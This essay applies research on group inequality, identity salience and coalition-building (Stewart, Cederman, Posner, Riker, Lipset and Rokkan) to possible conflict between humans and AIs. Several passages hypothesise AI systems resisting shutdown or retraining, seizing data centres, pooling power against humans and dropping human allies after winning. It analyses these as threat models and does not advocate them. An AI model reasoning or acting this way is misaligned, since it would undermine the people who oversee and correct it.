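Two towns can have the same vertical inequality but very different inequality between groups. Suppose that in both Easton and Weston, tenants earn 10 a year and landowners earn 30. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of vertical inequality, runs from 0 when everyone earns the same to 1 when one person earns everything. It is 0.25 in both towns. But Easton's Catholics earn 10 on average and its Protestants 30, while in Weston both groups average 20. Someone who knew only the Gini coefficients would expect the same amount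 of conflict in both towns.

In *Major findings and conclusions on the relationship between horizontal inequalities and conflict*, Stewart, Brown and Langer (2007) count inequalities between groups in political power, public services and the recognition of customs, as well as in income. They also count the denial of citizenship, which can deprive people of the right to work or to join a union. They think conflict is most likely when a group is disadvantaged both economically and politically, because its leaders then have a motive to rebel and its ordinary members have a motive to follow them.

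Côte d'Ivoire is one of their examples. Northerners were poorer than southerners for decades, but President Houphouët-Boigny included northern leaders in government and the country stayed peaceful. Later governments barred a northern candidate, Alassane Ouattara, from the presidential elections of 1995 and 2000, and war broke out in 2002. In Malaysia, the Chinese earned over 1.6 times as much as the Malays in 2005, but the Malays dominated politics, so their leaders had little reason to rebel.

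### From inequality to violence

Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, describe how inequality could lead to war. People first have to see themselves as a group and compare their position with that of other groups. If they judge the difference unjust, they may become angry and resentful. Leaders can then use this grievance to recruit, and existing networks of relatives and neighbours help organise the recruits and punish people who don't join. Violence becomes likely if the government won't give up any of its advantages.

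Any of these steps can fail. Stewart and colleagues report a survey in Ghana and Nigeria in which most people saw very little difference between groups in access to education, although school records showed large differences. The respondents may have been comparing themselves with their neighbours, when most of the gap was between regions. In the Nigerian city of Calabar, some leaders felt excluded and tried to mobilise their groups, but members of those groups thought they were being treated well.

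Cederman and colleagues inferred grievances from a link between inequality and war rather than measuring them, so their statistics can't show whether anger connected the two.

### How strong is the link?

Earlier studies found no link between inequality and conflict. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, studied wars between 1960 and 1999 and concluded that the variables most obviously related to grievance explained little. They measured income inequality with the Gini coefficient, as did another influential study, by James Fearon and David Laitin. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, object that such indicators miss political exclusion and other group grievances.

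The political scientist Gudrun Østby tested group inequality directly in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, using data on schooling and possessions such as radios, refrigerators and bicycles from household surveys in 36 developing countries. In a related analysis for 1986 to 2003, she compared each country's capital region with the rest of the country. An otherwise average country had about a 3.8% chance of a new civil conflict in a given year. If its inequality in possessions was as high as in the most unequal 5% of cases, the chance was about 9.5%. But she had only 36 outbreaks, and some of the surveys came after the fighting, which may itself have made regions unequal.

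Cederman and colleagues covered the whole world by combining two maps. One showed where politically relevant ethnic groups lived, and the other estimated economic output in 1990 for squares one degree of latitude and longitude across. Laying one over the other gave an income per head for each group, which they compared with the national average:

inequality = [ln(g / G)]²

Here g is the group's income per head and G is the country's. The measure is 0 for a group with the average income, and it has the same value for a group with half the average as for one with twice the average. Experts also judged whether each group had any share of executive power. The main sample covered 1991 to 2005 and had 3,967 observations (each one group in one year) and 42 outbreaks of conflict.

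In the main model, the coefficient on inequality is 1.734. A group with half or twice the average income scores 0.48 on the inequality measure, which multiplies its odds of conflict by e^(1.734 × 0.48), or about 2.3. For a group with a third or three times the average income, the factor is about 8. Exclusion from power multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so an excluded group with half the average income has about 7.4 times the odds of an included group with average income.

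The size of the income effect depends a lot on the sample. Cederman and colleagues left out groups of fewer than 500,000 people because their map was too coarse. In a simpler model that included these groups, having half the average income multiplied a group's odds of conflict by only about 1.4. The income factor was also about 1.4 when they extended the main sample back to 1946, while the factor for exclusion rose to about 4. Worse measurement may partly explain the smaller income effects, since the researchers had to apply the 1990 map to earlier decades. Still, exclusion from power looks like a more dependable warning sign than low income.

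The map also shows where wealth is produced rather than who enjoys it. The Ijaw of the Niger Delta appear rich because of the oil under their land. But oil doesn't explain the whole pattern, because rich groups still fought more often when Cederman and colleagues excluded oil income from the analysis. These groups may feel that the state takes their earnings to subsidise poorer regions, as many people did in Slovenia and Croatia before Yugoslavia broke up.

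Østby and Cederman disagree about how the two inequalities combine. In Østby's data, political exclusion had no effect by itself but made inequality between regions more dangerous. Cederman and colleagues found that exclusion raised the risk by itself and that the two effects added up on the scale of their model. The disagreement matters for a group that is rich but powerless. Such a group should be fairly safe if Stewart is right about Malaysia, but at risk on both counts if Cederman's results hold.

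Evidence from within countries is mixed too. Stewart and colleagues report that Indonesian districts with unequal child mortality between groups had more deadly communal violence, while ordinary income inequality made no difference. But Gubler and colleagues, in the study described earlier, found more deaths where Muslims and Christians had similar incomes. Groups may resent higher child mortality more than lower income, or the two teams may have classed different districts as unequal because they used different measures.

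Overall, the research supports a moderate link between group inequality and conflict. A 2018 review by Hillesund, Bahgat and colleagues, *Horizontal inequality and armed conflict*, found solid support for the claim that economic and political inequality make violence more likely among relatively deprived groups. The evidence for rich groups is weaker.

### Do rebels need a reason or an opportunity?

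Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), in *Beyond greed and grievance*, propose that rebellion will occur wherever it is militarily and financially feasible. The rebels' motive can be almost anything, because it depends on which organisation takes the opportunity first. They note that rebel armies are expensive. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka spent an estimated $200 million to $350 million a year, while Britain's Conservative Party, a rich opposition party at the time, spent about $50 million.

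A study of 71 civil wars in a sample of 172 countries found no effect of inequality on the risk of war. The risk was higher in countries with many young men and in those with mountainous terrain, and lower in former French colonies in Africa while France still guaranteed their security. Two countries that differed greatly in these three factors but were average in other respects would have risks of 0.6% and 32.9% over five years.

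That contrast is less decisive than it looks. The effect of mountains was not statistically significant, and the effect of young men was only close to significant. The authors also admit that mountain regions may be unusually poor, which would be a grievance. In another example, they give a territory made up of five countries where rebellion is easy a 99.8% chance of at least one war. But they put the risk in each country at 28.5%, which gives only about an 81% chance if the five risks are independent.

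The two accounts are compatible because Collier and colleagues compared countries, while Cederman and colleagues compared groups. Feasibility could largely determine which countries have wars, and inequality could help determine which groups within them fight. Østby's results also suggest that both matter. Where schooling was very unequal between regions, she estimated a yearly conflict risk of about 14% in democracies and 7% in autocracies. She argues that deprived groups in an autocracy may be just as angry as those in a democracy but have less chance to organise.

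AIs under close supervision would be more like the subjects of an autocracy, so their good behaviour would be poor evidence that they had no reason to rebel.

### How conflict changes identity

So far the groups have been fixed, but people can also change which group they care about. Nicholas Sambanis and Moses Shayo modelled this in their 2013 paper *Social Identification and Ethnic Conflict*. People in their model can identify with their ethnic group or with the nation. Besides material gains, they care about the status of the group they identify with and about how much they resemble its typical member. In simplified form, the appeal of a group is

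γ × status − β × distance

where distance measures how unlike the group a person feels, and γ and β are the weights she gives to status and distance.

Suppose an Eastonian gives status and distance a weight of 1 each. The town has a status of 6 and she is at a distance of 2 from its typical resident, so its appeal is 4. Catholics have a status of 4 and she is at a distance of 1 from them, so their appeal is 3. She thinks of herself as an Eastonian first. Then a riot destroys the market and the town's status falls to 4. Its appeal is now 2, less than the Catholics' 3, so she begins to identify as a Catholic. She cares more about how Catholics fare against Protestants and is readier to fight, which may damage the town further.

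The same process can work in reverse, with peace raising the town's status and making people care less about the religious division. Sambanis and Shayo show that two similar societies can therefore settle into different conditions, one peaceful and the other violent. A small but powerful group of radicals can also push a peaceful society into violence.

The human–AI line could plausibly become salient among humans in this way. An analyst at a bank that employs both people and AIs may take pride in the bank. If saboteurs attack its data centre and the bank responds by replacing more staff with AIs, she may start to think of herself as a human first. It's less clear that the model describes AIs. An AI might have no interest in status, and a developer could train it to identify with the bank far more directly than any politician can shape a voter's loyalties.

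### What the law allows AIs

As of October 2026, no country with a large AI industry is known to let an AI system own property, make a contract in its own name or sue. Software can already agree to a purchase without a human reading the terms, and nearly every US state has a statute recognising such contracts. But these contracts bind the people or companies that use the software. When Air Canada suggested in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea and made the airline pay. Courts in the United States and Britain have also refused to accept an AI as the inventor on a patent.

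At least three US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The same laws deny personhood to animals and features of the environment, so legislators were probably thinking as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about AI. In 2025 Ohio legislators introduced a bill that would go further by forbidding AI systems to own property, manage a company or marry.

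On these dimensions, the division between humans and AIs is also a division in legal rights, since every human can own property and go to court and no AI can. Property alone gave an index of only 0.10 in the invented population earlier, but some humans there owned nothing. Companies are a partial exception because they have legal rights without being human, but humans own them, directly or through other organisations.

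AIs also can't vote or hold office, so they are disadvantaged both economically and politically. Stewart and colleagues would consider this the most dangerous combination if AIs were an ethnic group. They cite Matthew Gibney's view that contributions and ties to a society should confer a right to citizenship. An AI system that had run a hospital's pharmacy for ten years would have a fair claim to citizenship under that principle, if such a claim made sense for an AI at all.

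Inequality between AIs and humans may not turn their division into conflict. Horizontal inequality harms people partly because they care how their group is doing, and nobody knows whether AIs care about that or anything else. An AI can recite the laws that deny it property without minding them. Those laws create an objective inequality, which is the first step in Cederman's account, but they don't show that AIs resent it.

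### Would property and contracts keep the peace?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans should give AIs some legal rights to protect humans, whether or not AIs can suffer. They consider AIs that can plan over long periods and have goals humans don't share. Humans would want to switch off or retrain these AIs, and the AIs would want to prevent that.

As an invented example, suppose humans and AIs each get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein think humans and such AIs would be in one by default.

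Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then sell its work to humans year after year. If this trade is worth an extra 4 to each side, lasting peace is worth 7, and attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5. The rights depend on each other, because an AI gains little from a promise of payment if it can't enforce the promise or if anyone may take the money afterwards. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer needless harm, which some animals have, would do little for human safety, because it would not create any trade that a war would destroy.

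Trade doesn't guarantee peace even in this example. If humans expect an attack, they still do better by attacking (1 rather than 0), and the same is true of the AIs. Each side needs some confidence that the other will keep trading.

Matthew Barnett makes a related argument that doesn't rely on special treaties between humans and AIs. He expects capable AIs to grow rich by selling their labour, and thinks they would have little to gain from robbing people much poorer than themselves. Like Hanson, he expects AIs to respect property rules that they rely on themselves. He notes that societies don't usually confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. AIs will also become obsolete, and might want rules that protect them when they do.

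Critics replied that AIs might eventually find human labour worthless and human cities more valuable as raw material than as cities. Barnett answers that humans could live on capital and pensions, as retired people do. Dai's objection to Hanson applies here too, because AIs that could merge, or that wrote separate rules for themselves, would no longer need the property law that protects humans.

A more immediate objection is that rights would add to AIs' power. An AI with its own money could rent computers its developer doesn't control, hire people and pay for lobbying. On Collier's view, this makes rebellion more likely because it removes the financial obstacle, even if the AI has less to complain about. On Stewart's view, the same reform removes a cause of conflict. But it could also put AIs in a position like that of the Slovenes, who were richer than the Yugoslav average and resented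 paying for others.

The case for trade seems strongest for AIs that humans can still restrain but can't fully trust. These AIs would have something to gain from behaving well, and attacking would still be risky for them. Limits on how much an AI could own might help humans restrain it for longer, but would also give it less to lose. For AIs that humans couldn't restrain, the proposal depends on humans having something the AIs want and can't take.

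### When humans are the ones losing

Inequality between humans and AIs could also leave humans worse off. If AIs do most of the work, many people may lose their incomes. They may also lose much of their bargaining power, because people can't threaten to strike at a company that has no human staff.

But as long as AIs can't own anything, the money goes to other humans. An accountant replaced by an AI would have a grievance against the AI's owners, and perhaps against a government that let it happen. The conflict would be about AI, but with humans on both sides. If AIs could legally own property, the conflict could shift to the human–AI line, because some of the richest parties in the economy would then be AIs. So while Salib and Goldstein's reform might give AIs less reason to attack humans, it might also give humans more reason to attack AIs.

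In the short term, humans would still have the votes, so a world with rich AIs would resemble Malaysia, where the poorer but politically dominant group could use the state to improve its position. But Malays were part of a large majority, and the state needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If most tax revenue came from AIs or the firms that ran them, governments might listen to humans less. Humans would then surely notice that they were behind in both wealth and power.

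How people treat newcomers may matter more than how many arrive. In *Internal Migration, Inequality and Urban Social Disorder*, Østby compared 34 African and Asian cities and found that migration from the countryside was not by itself associated with more unrest. Lethal violence was more common where migrants were worse off than other residents and where schooling was poor and unequal. AIs differ from migrants in many ways, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a large number of AIs in the workforce would by itself cause violence.

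### Is grievance needed at all?

An AI might seize a data centre without feeling wronged. If its goal is to prove theorems, more computers will help it prove more of them, and it can't prove any if someone switches it off. This motive comes simply from having a goal and being able to plan. Treating the AI more fairly would help only if it changed what the AI could gain or lose.

Inequality would still affect an AI that was incapable of resentment. One that owns nothing and expects to be retrained next week loses little if a rebellion fails. Collier and colleagues make a similar point about poor countries, where a young man gives up less income by joining a rebel army because he has few other ways to earn a living. Property and a secure future could therefore discourage such an AI from rebelling.

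Human rebels need grievances partly because each of them would rather let others do the fighting. Cederman and colleagues call the perception of injustice a formidable tool of recruitment, but an AI that can copy itself hardly needs to recruit. Grievance also leads people to take risks for strangers in their own group. An AI that only wants to prove theorems has no such reason to help an AI that wants to sell insurance. It would help if both stood to gain from an alliance, but humans might offer it a better deal.

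## How does the size of the arena decide which division matters?

An AI without grievances would join whoever offered it the most. What allies can offer depends partly on how many members share the gains and whether the group is strong enough to win. Both depend on the arena, the setting of a contest for power. Weston's 500 tenants are half the town, so they could hope to control its council. In a national election, they would be too few for anyone to campaign for their votes as Weston tenants.

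The political scientist Daniel Posner argues that this is why the same division can dominate politics in one place and hardly matter in another. He studied ethnic groups in southern Africa, but his reasoning also applies, though imperfectly, to humans and AIs.

### The Chewa and the Tumbuka

The colonial border between Zambia and Malawi runs through the homelands of the Chewa and the Tumbuka, so both peoples live in both countries. Posner (2004), in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, treated this as a natural experiment, meaning that history had put similar people in different conditions, roughly as a researcher might have.

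Posner found that the cultural differences between Chewas and Tumbukas were the same on both sides of the Malawi-Zambia border, but that the division mattered far more in Malawi's politics. Fayyad (2018), in *What Drives Political Divides*, adds that in Malawi the groups support opposing parties and are less inclined to marry each other. In Zambia they support the same party and see each other as fellow "easterners", although their economic conditions are similar in both countries.

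Posner attributes the difference to the size of the groups. Chewas and Tumbukas each make up a large part of Malawi's population, so a politician who wins over either group has a good start towards winning the country. In Zambia both groups are small, so a politician gains little by setting one against the other. In his interview with Fayyad, Posner says, "What comes first is the competition for something." Politicians then look for a social division that will help them win it.

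Comparing the same two peoples across a border rules out many other explanations, but the two countries also had different governments. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, made Chewa the national language and dropped Tumbuka from official use, which could have given Tumbukas a grievance regardless of the groups' sizes. Size may still matter, because a president is more likely to build his rule on a group large enough to support it. But with only two countries, this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of Banda's policies.

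### Tribe and language in Zambia

Better evidence comes from Zambia, where the groups stayed the same while the elections changed. In *Institutions and Ethnic Politics in Africa* (2005), Posner explains that Zambians can describe themselves either by tribe or by language. Most of the country's seventy or so tribes belong to one of four large language groups. Each language shares its name with its largest tribe, so "a Bemba" may mean a member of the Bemba tribe, about 16% of the population, or a Bemba speaker, about 38%.

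Posner came across this ambiguity when he began working in Zambia in 1993, according to MIT News. People complained to him that Bembas controlled the government, but the officials in question told him they were Bisa, Lunda or Mambwe. Each side could find figures to support it. Between 1965 and 1999, Bemba-speakers held an average of 35% of cabinet posts, while members of the Bemba tribe held 11%. Neither figure is higher than the group's share of the population, although Bemba-speakers held 55% of the six most powerful posts.

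Zambians tended to identify with their language group when several parties competed, from 1964 to 1972 and again from 1991, and with their tribe from 1973 to 1991, when Zambia allowed only one party. Under one-party rule everyone knew who would be president, so voters could affect only who represented their district in parliament. The candidates in a rural district usually spoke the same language, so voters could tell them apart by tribe but not by language. When several parties competed, voters were also choosing a national government, and no tribe was large enough to win nationally.

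Cherry Gertzel and her colleagues at the University of Zambia had already noticed that people voted with a different kind of ethnic group in the 1973 election than in 1968, but they didn't explain the change. Ethnicity mattered a great deal in both elections. Posner also found a shift from local to broader identities in Kenya, which returned to multi-party elections in 1992.

The same people changed how they identified themselves and later changed back, so deep cultural differences can't be the whole explanation. Posner's account predicts that Zambians would talk about language rather than tribe once one-party rule ended. The end of one-party rule also changed other things, such as what people could safely say in public, but it isn't obvious why greater freedom of speech would have this effect.

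### The smallest coalition that can win

Posner's theory uses the minimum winning coalition, which is a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. The political scientist William Riker made the idea famous in 1962. He thought that if the winners of a contest divide a fixed prize, each unnecessary member reduces the others' shares. If ten people vote by majority on how to split £600, six of them can take £100 each, whereas a coalition of all ten would get only £60 each.

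Posner assumes that a single leader wins power, shares the prize equally within his own group and gives nothing to anyone else. The group with the most votes wins, and everyone knows how large the groups are. Each person belongs to one group on each division but can act as a member of only one group at a time. People choose whichever group will bring them the most.

A member of the Bemba tribe would rather share with the 16% in his tribe than with the 38% who speak his language. But if his tribe stood alone in a national election, any larger language group could beat it, so he has to settle for his language group. In his own district, where the other groups are smaller, he can side with his tribe instead.

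### Two firms

The same reasoning works for firms with both human and AI members. Suppose firms A and B are competing for control of some resource, power can be measured, and AIs can use their power as they choose. Suppose also that the humans and AIs in the two firms hold the following shares of power, which are invented numbers.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs | 35 | 30 | 65 |
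| Humans | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Two groups are strong enough to win: all the AIs, with 65, and firm A, with 55. Firm A's AIs belong to both, so their choice decides which one forms. If the winners share the prize in proportion to their power, firm A's AIs would get 35/55 (about 64%) with their human colleagues and 35/65 (about 54%) with the other AIs, so they do better with the firm. The humans in firm A also prefer this coalition, since it is the smallest winning one that includes them.

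Each of the other groups has an interest in how people see the contest. Firm B's AIs would insist that it is between humans and AIs, because no other division puts them on the winning side. Firm B's humans lose whether the contest is between firms or between humans and AIs. In Posner's model, people in their position try to introduce a new division. For example, they might point out that half of firm A's staff are foreigners, if that were true and people cared about it.

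Opponents also try to choose labels for each other. When a former ally of Zambia's ruling party founded the United Progressive Party in 1971, the government called it a party for Bembas and arrested its two most senior non-Bemba leaders. The label limited the party's appeal in the rest of the country. Firm B could likewise describe firm A as a company run by machines, hoping that firm A's humans would change sides and bring their 20 units of power with them.

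Size doesn't always favour the firm. Suppose instead that firm A has 25 for its humans and 35 for its AIs, while firm B has 22 for its humans and 18 for its AIs. The AIs together have 53, and firm A has 60. Firm A's AIs would get about 66% of the prize in an all-AI coalition and 58% with their own firm, so they should side with the other AIs. In general, they prefer the weaker partner, as long as the coalition still wins.

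Losing some power could therefore make humans more attractive as allies, because they would claim less of the prize. But if firm A's AIs held more than 50 by themselves, they could win without a partner, and by Riker's reasoning they would leave the humans out.

### A smaller arena

Now suppose the contest is over how firm A should spend its own budget. The arena contains only the firm's 55 units of power. Everyone in it belongs to firm A, so loyalty to the firm can no longer separate one side from the other, just as language couldn't separate candidates in a Zambian village where everyone spoke Bemba. The remaining division is between humans and AIs, and the AIs have a majority, with 35 of the 55 units.

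If size matters in this way, disputes between humans and AIs should appear inside firms before they appear between firms. Mergers could also make such disputes more important. If firm A bought firm B, the AIs would hold 65 of the 100 units in a single company, with no outside competitor to unite them with their human colleagues. A world with one dominant developer would then be more likely to divide between humans and AIs than a world with many, unless divisions by nation or lineage replaced the division between firms.

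Victory can shrink the arena too. Once firm A has beaten firm B, the remaining contest is over the gains, and only members of firm A take part. Posner's model excludes a split at this stage because it assumes that the winners share equally, but his account of Zambia describes one. Politicians from Luapula Province, where people speak Bemba, had helped bring the ruling party to power, and by the late 1960s they were complaining that Bemba-speakers in Northern Province got most of the rewards. In 1969 they publicly rejected a candidate for parliament because he came from the north. They also spread a story that he had called them "dumb fishermen", for which a researcher later found little basis. In the 1990s, when Zambia had a president from Luapula, northerners complained instead.

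Kokotajlo's forecast that AI factions will drop their human allies once they have won follows a similar logic. But the Zambian quarrels were about jobs and budgets, which is much less extreme than one group getting rid of another. A coalition that expects to fight again also has a reason to treat its members well.

Even inside firm A, the AIs may not act together. Suppose they belong to two lineages, one with 20 units of power and the other with 15. The humans also have 20, so no group has a majority and any two can win. The smaller lineage would get 15/35 of the prize whether it joined the humans or the other AIs. Size gives it no reason to prefer either partner, so its choice might depend on trust, habit or how well each had treated it before.

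In national elections every voter is human, so a politician can't appeal to one group of voters against another by promising to favour humans. She can blame AIs for lost jobs, but voters will then divide into those who have lost from AI and those who have gained. This may be one reason the phrase "we humans" has had so little effect on how people vote.

### Where the calculation fails

The calculation for the two firms assumes that a bare majority takes everything. That is roughly true in a parliament, but in a violent conflict a side with 55% of the power might well lose. Riker expected coalitions to be larger than necessary when people were unsure of each side's strength. Suppose firm A alone would win with probability 0.7 and all the AIs together with probability 0.9. Firm A's AIs can then expect about 45% of the prize with their firm (0.7 × 35/55) and 48% with the other AIs (0.9 × 35/65),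 so uncertainty about winning would lead them to side with the other AIs instead. Firms that hide their AIs' abilities from competitors would add to this uncertainty.

It also assumes that the winners can divide the gains. Money and computing time can be split, and one AI's share leaves less for the others. But an AI in firm A would be no less safe from being switched off if firm B's AIs were safe too, so Riker's reason for keeping a coalition small does not apply to that kind of prize. AIs that wanted computing power would do well to side with their own firm in the first example, but AIs that mainly wanted to stop humans from retraining them would do better to recruit every AI they could. This seems to me the most serious weakness in applying Posner's theory to AIs.

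Bargains may also fail. If everyone kept their promises, Firm A's AIs would get 64% of the prize with their human colleagues and 54% with the other AIs. They would choose the other AIs if they trusted those AIs completely and thought there was more than about a 15% chance that the humans would cheat them out of their whole share. Dai suggests that AIs could merge, which would make promises between them unusually safe. But AIs from competing firms might trust each other less than they trusted the people they worked with.

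Finally, partners don't have to share in proportion to their power. Firm B's AIs get nothing if firm A wins, so they might offer firm A's AIs 70% of the prize to change sides. The humans in firm A could respond by offering 75%, and the bidding could continue, so we can tell from size who can bid but not who will win.

### Rival explanations of salience

Other researchers doubt that people choose their groups mainly by size. *Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict* proposes that voters identify with a group that has interests close to their own and the strongest policy conflict with outsiders. If the two firms disagreed only about market share, while humans and AIs disagreed about whether humans could switch AIs off, this theory would predict a division between humans and AIs, even if a coalition based on firm were smaller.

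Political parties may have more influence than either theory allows. *Building Blocs* argues that whether a religious difference becomes salient in a war or recession depends partly on whether parties make an issue of it, though they can't do so at will. Dowd's *The Rise and Fall of Ethnically Dominated Party Systems* also looks for a supply-side explanation of the salience of ethnicity, which earlier theories explained mainly by changes in popular demand. AIs have no party to make an issue of their position, so on this view the division between humans and AIs might not become salient for a long time, even if AIs were a group of useful size.

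Shared gains may be a poor way to hold a coalition together. Levitsky and Way argue that the most durable ruling parties rely on something other than material rewards, such as ideology, ethnicity or a shared experience of violent struggle. They cite Zambia, where defections undermined the regime in 1990–91. If AIs in a developer bloc stayed only for their share of the gains, they might leave as readily as the Zambian politicians did. An AI that its developer had trained to be loyal might stay even if it could do better elsewhere.

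Size still matters despite these objections. Posner's evidence from Zambia is hard to explain without it, and his critics mostly add conditions to his argument. To matter, a division probably needs both a group of useful size and something its members care about. When group sizes allow several coalitions, people's attitudes towards potential partners could decide which one forms.

### Bargaining with a partner labelled "AI"

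For a human in firm A, one such attitude is how she feels about sharing the gains with an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, in which 2,234 participants in the United States played an online game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it and holding it for ten seconds, and a player outside the agreement got nothing. Points were worth money, but their value fell every second, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly.

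Each player saw a label, "Human" or "AI", beside each of the other two. All the players were actually human, and nobody knew their own label. Any two of the three could win together, so size gave no reason to prefer one partner to the other. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to how people played, so the labels couldn't reflect differences in skill.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI did worse.

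| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |

The gap in average payoff is about 18%. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of it to worse terms and 29% to exclusion. The players labelled AI usually got into the agreement but received less from it. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out.

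The difference appeared in the first offers. Players with one opponent of each kind offered the "human" about 3.3 points and the "AI" about 2.5. Players who were themselves labelled AI also favoured the "human", which is not surprising, as they didn't know that others saw them as AIs. Real AIs would know that they were AIs and might offer more to each other.

The gap was larger when humans seemed to be in the majority. It was £0.223 per round in groups with two "humans" and one "AI", compared with £0.117 in groups with one "human" and two "AIs". When a "human" in a group with two "humans" made a deal with only one other player, that player was the other "human" 63% of the time. An AI whose colleagues are all human might therefore get a worse deal than one that works with another AI as well, although Godazgar and colleagues had not planned in advance to compare the two kinds of group.

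Working for a human didn't clearly help the AIs. Some participants read that the AIs acted independently, and others read that another player might have handed their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 per round in the first case and £0.148 in the second. Godazgar and colleagues had expected a clear improvement and didn't find one, but their test could not quite rule out a small effect. If the result holds, people who send an AI to bargain for them may lose money by doing so, even when everyone knows that a human will receive the proceeds.

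Godazgar and colleagues also found that 58% of agreements included all three players, which Riker's theory doesn't predict, because two players could always have kept everything for themselves. The last to join received about 2.6 fewer points than the first, but the other two still gave something to a player whose consent they didn't need. This matters for the two firms because a winning coalition might keep its weaker members on poor terms instead of dropping them. Players labelled AI received less in these three-player agreements as well.

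The experiment has limits. About 9% of participants said they had doubted that the "AIs" were real. Around a thousand people who had joined a group dropped out or failed a check, and Godazgar and colleagues don't report whether this happened more often with one label than the other. The stakes were also tiny, with a bonus of at most about £3.

More importantly, the players could divide themselves only by the human and AI labels, like people inside firm A, where everyone belongs to the same firm. The experiment shows that Americans treat strangers differently when they believe them to be AIs, and that this affects who gets what. It can't show whether a human would still favour a human from a competing firm over an AI from her own. Researchers could test this by giving each player a team as well as a label, with both humans and AIs on each team.

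A penalty of this size could change the outcome for the two firms. In the first example, firm A's AIs would choose the other AIs if their human colleagues cut their share by more than about 15%. A cut of 18%, the whole gap in the experiment, would leave them with 52% of the prize instead of 64%, slightly less than the 54% they could get in an all-AI coalition. A cut of about 12%, the gap in terms alone, would leave them with 56%, so they would have a reason to stay. These figures come from different games, so it is partly luck that they are so close, but humans who insist on giving AI partners a smaller share could push those partners towards the other AIs.

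## Do lines drawn at a turning point last?

People who offer AI partners a smaller share today might offer a fair one next year. But some divisions outlast the circumstances that produced them, because people build laws and organisations around them. Lipset and Rokkan thought this had happened in Western Europe, where many people in the 1960s still voted for parties that had formed around the conflicts of their grandparents' time. If something similar can happen between humans and AIs, early choices about AIs could matter long after today's systems are obsolete.

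### Two revolutions and four cleavages

Lipset and Rokkan traced most party conflict in Western Europe to two upheavals. The first, which they called the National Revolution, started in France. After 1789, governments increasingly tried to bring everyone in their territory under one administration and one culture. Provinces with their own language or religion resisted the capital, and churches resisted the state. The conflict between church and state was mainly about schools. Churches had for centuries claimed the right to educate children, and when governments made schooling compulsory and secular, many believers joined protest parties.

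The Industrial Revolution produced the other two cleavages. One set landowners and farmers against the new industrialists, and the second set workers and tenants against employers and owners. Workers' parties emerged in every country, so the cleavage between workers and employers made party systems more alike. Lipset and Rokkan attributed the main differences between countries to the other three cleavages.

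They explained those differences by critical junctures, short periods in which choices fix institutions or alignments for a long time. Their three junctures were the Reformation, the period after 1789 and early industrialisation. At each one, the people building the state had to choose allies, for example between landowners and urban business. Two options at each juncture give eight types of party system. Earlier choices also shaped later conflicts. In Lutheran countries the Reformation had made the church an agent of the state, so the church had no reason to oppose state schooling. In Catholic countries state schooling caused bitter fights some three hundred years after the Reformation.

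A period counts as a juncture if several alignments were possible and people then found it hard to leave the one they had chosen. It needn't be the most violent period of its time. Many of the parties that existed by the end of the First World War, for example, survived both fascism and the Second World War.

### What kept the parties in place

A group with a grievance doesn't automatically get a party of its own. Lipset and Rokkan described four thresholds that a new movement has to pass. The authorities must accept its protests as legitimate rather than treat them as a conspiracy. Its supporters need political rights, such as the vote. The movement must be able to win seats without joining an older party. Finally, a majority of seats must bring enough power to make major changes.

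Established parties could raise or lower these thresholds. In Norway, the party called the Left introduced a two-round voting system in 1906. In 1915 the Labour party won 32% of the votes but barely 15% of the seats, and Lipset and Rokkan thought this gap had done much to radicalise it. In Britain, the Liberals and Conservatives could have blocked Labour by joining forces, but they went on fighting each other. Labour had never won more than 42 of the 670 seats before the First World War, but it won 142 in 1922. The older parties in Belgium and the Nordic countries also distrusted one another too much to unite against the workers.

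By the 1920s most adults in these countries could vote, so a new party could no longer grow by recruiting large numbers of people who had never had a party. Lipset and Rokkan's freezing hypothesis was that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s, with a few significant exceptions. Unions and churches helped to keep voters loyal, as the Dutch networks of associations did. Electoral rules helped too, but Lipset and Rokkan warned against overstating their effect, because established parties had so much influence over the rules. They admitted that they could not easily explain how parties had renewed their support from one generation to the next.

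A frozen cleavage can still become less hostile. Workers' parties tended to grow more moderate once they held office, while those without power stayed more isolated from the rest of society. Lipset and Rokkan contrasted conflicts over wages or prices, which people can usually settle by bargaining, with "friend-foe" conflicts over morality and human destiny, which demand complete commitment. A lasting conflict between humans and AIs could in principle be handled through routine bargaining, such as annual pay talks.

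### Did the party systems stay frozen?

Bartolini and Mair tested the hypothesis in the same book that gave the three-part definition of a cleavage. They studied 303 elections in 13 Western European countries between 1885 and 1985, using volatility, the net change in parties' vote shares from one election to the next. It is usually calculated by adding up the sizes of the changes and dividing by two. If the socialists fall from 30% to 24%, the communists rise from 10% to 16%, and no other party's share changes, total volatility is (6 + 6) / 2 = 6. Volatility across the class cleavage is 0, because the left's combined share is still 40%.

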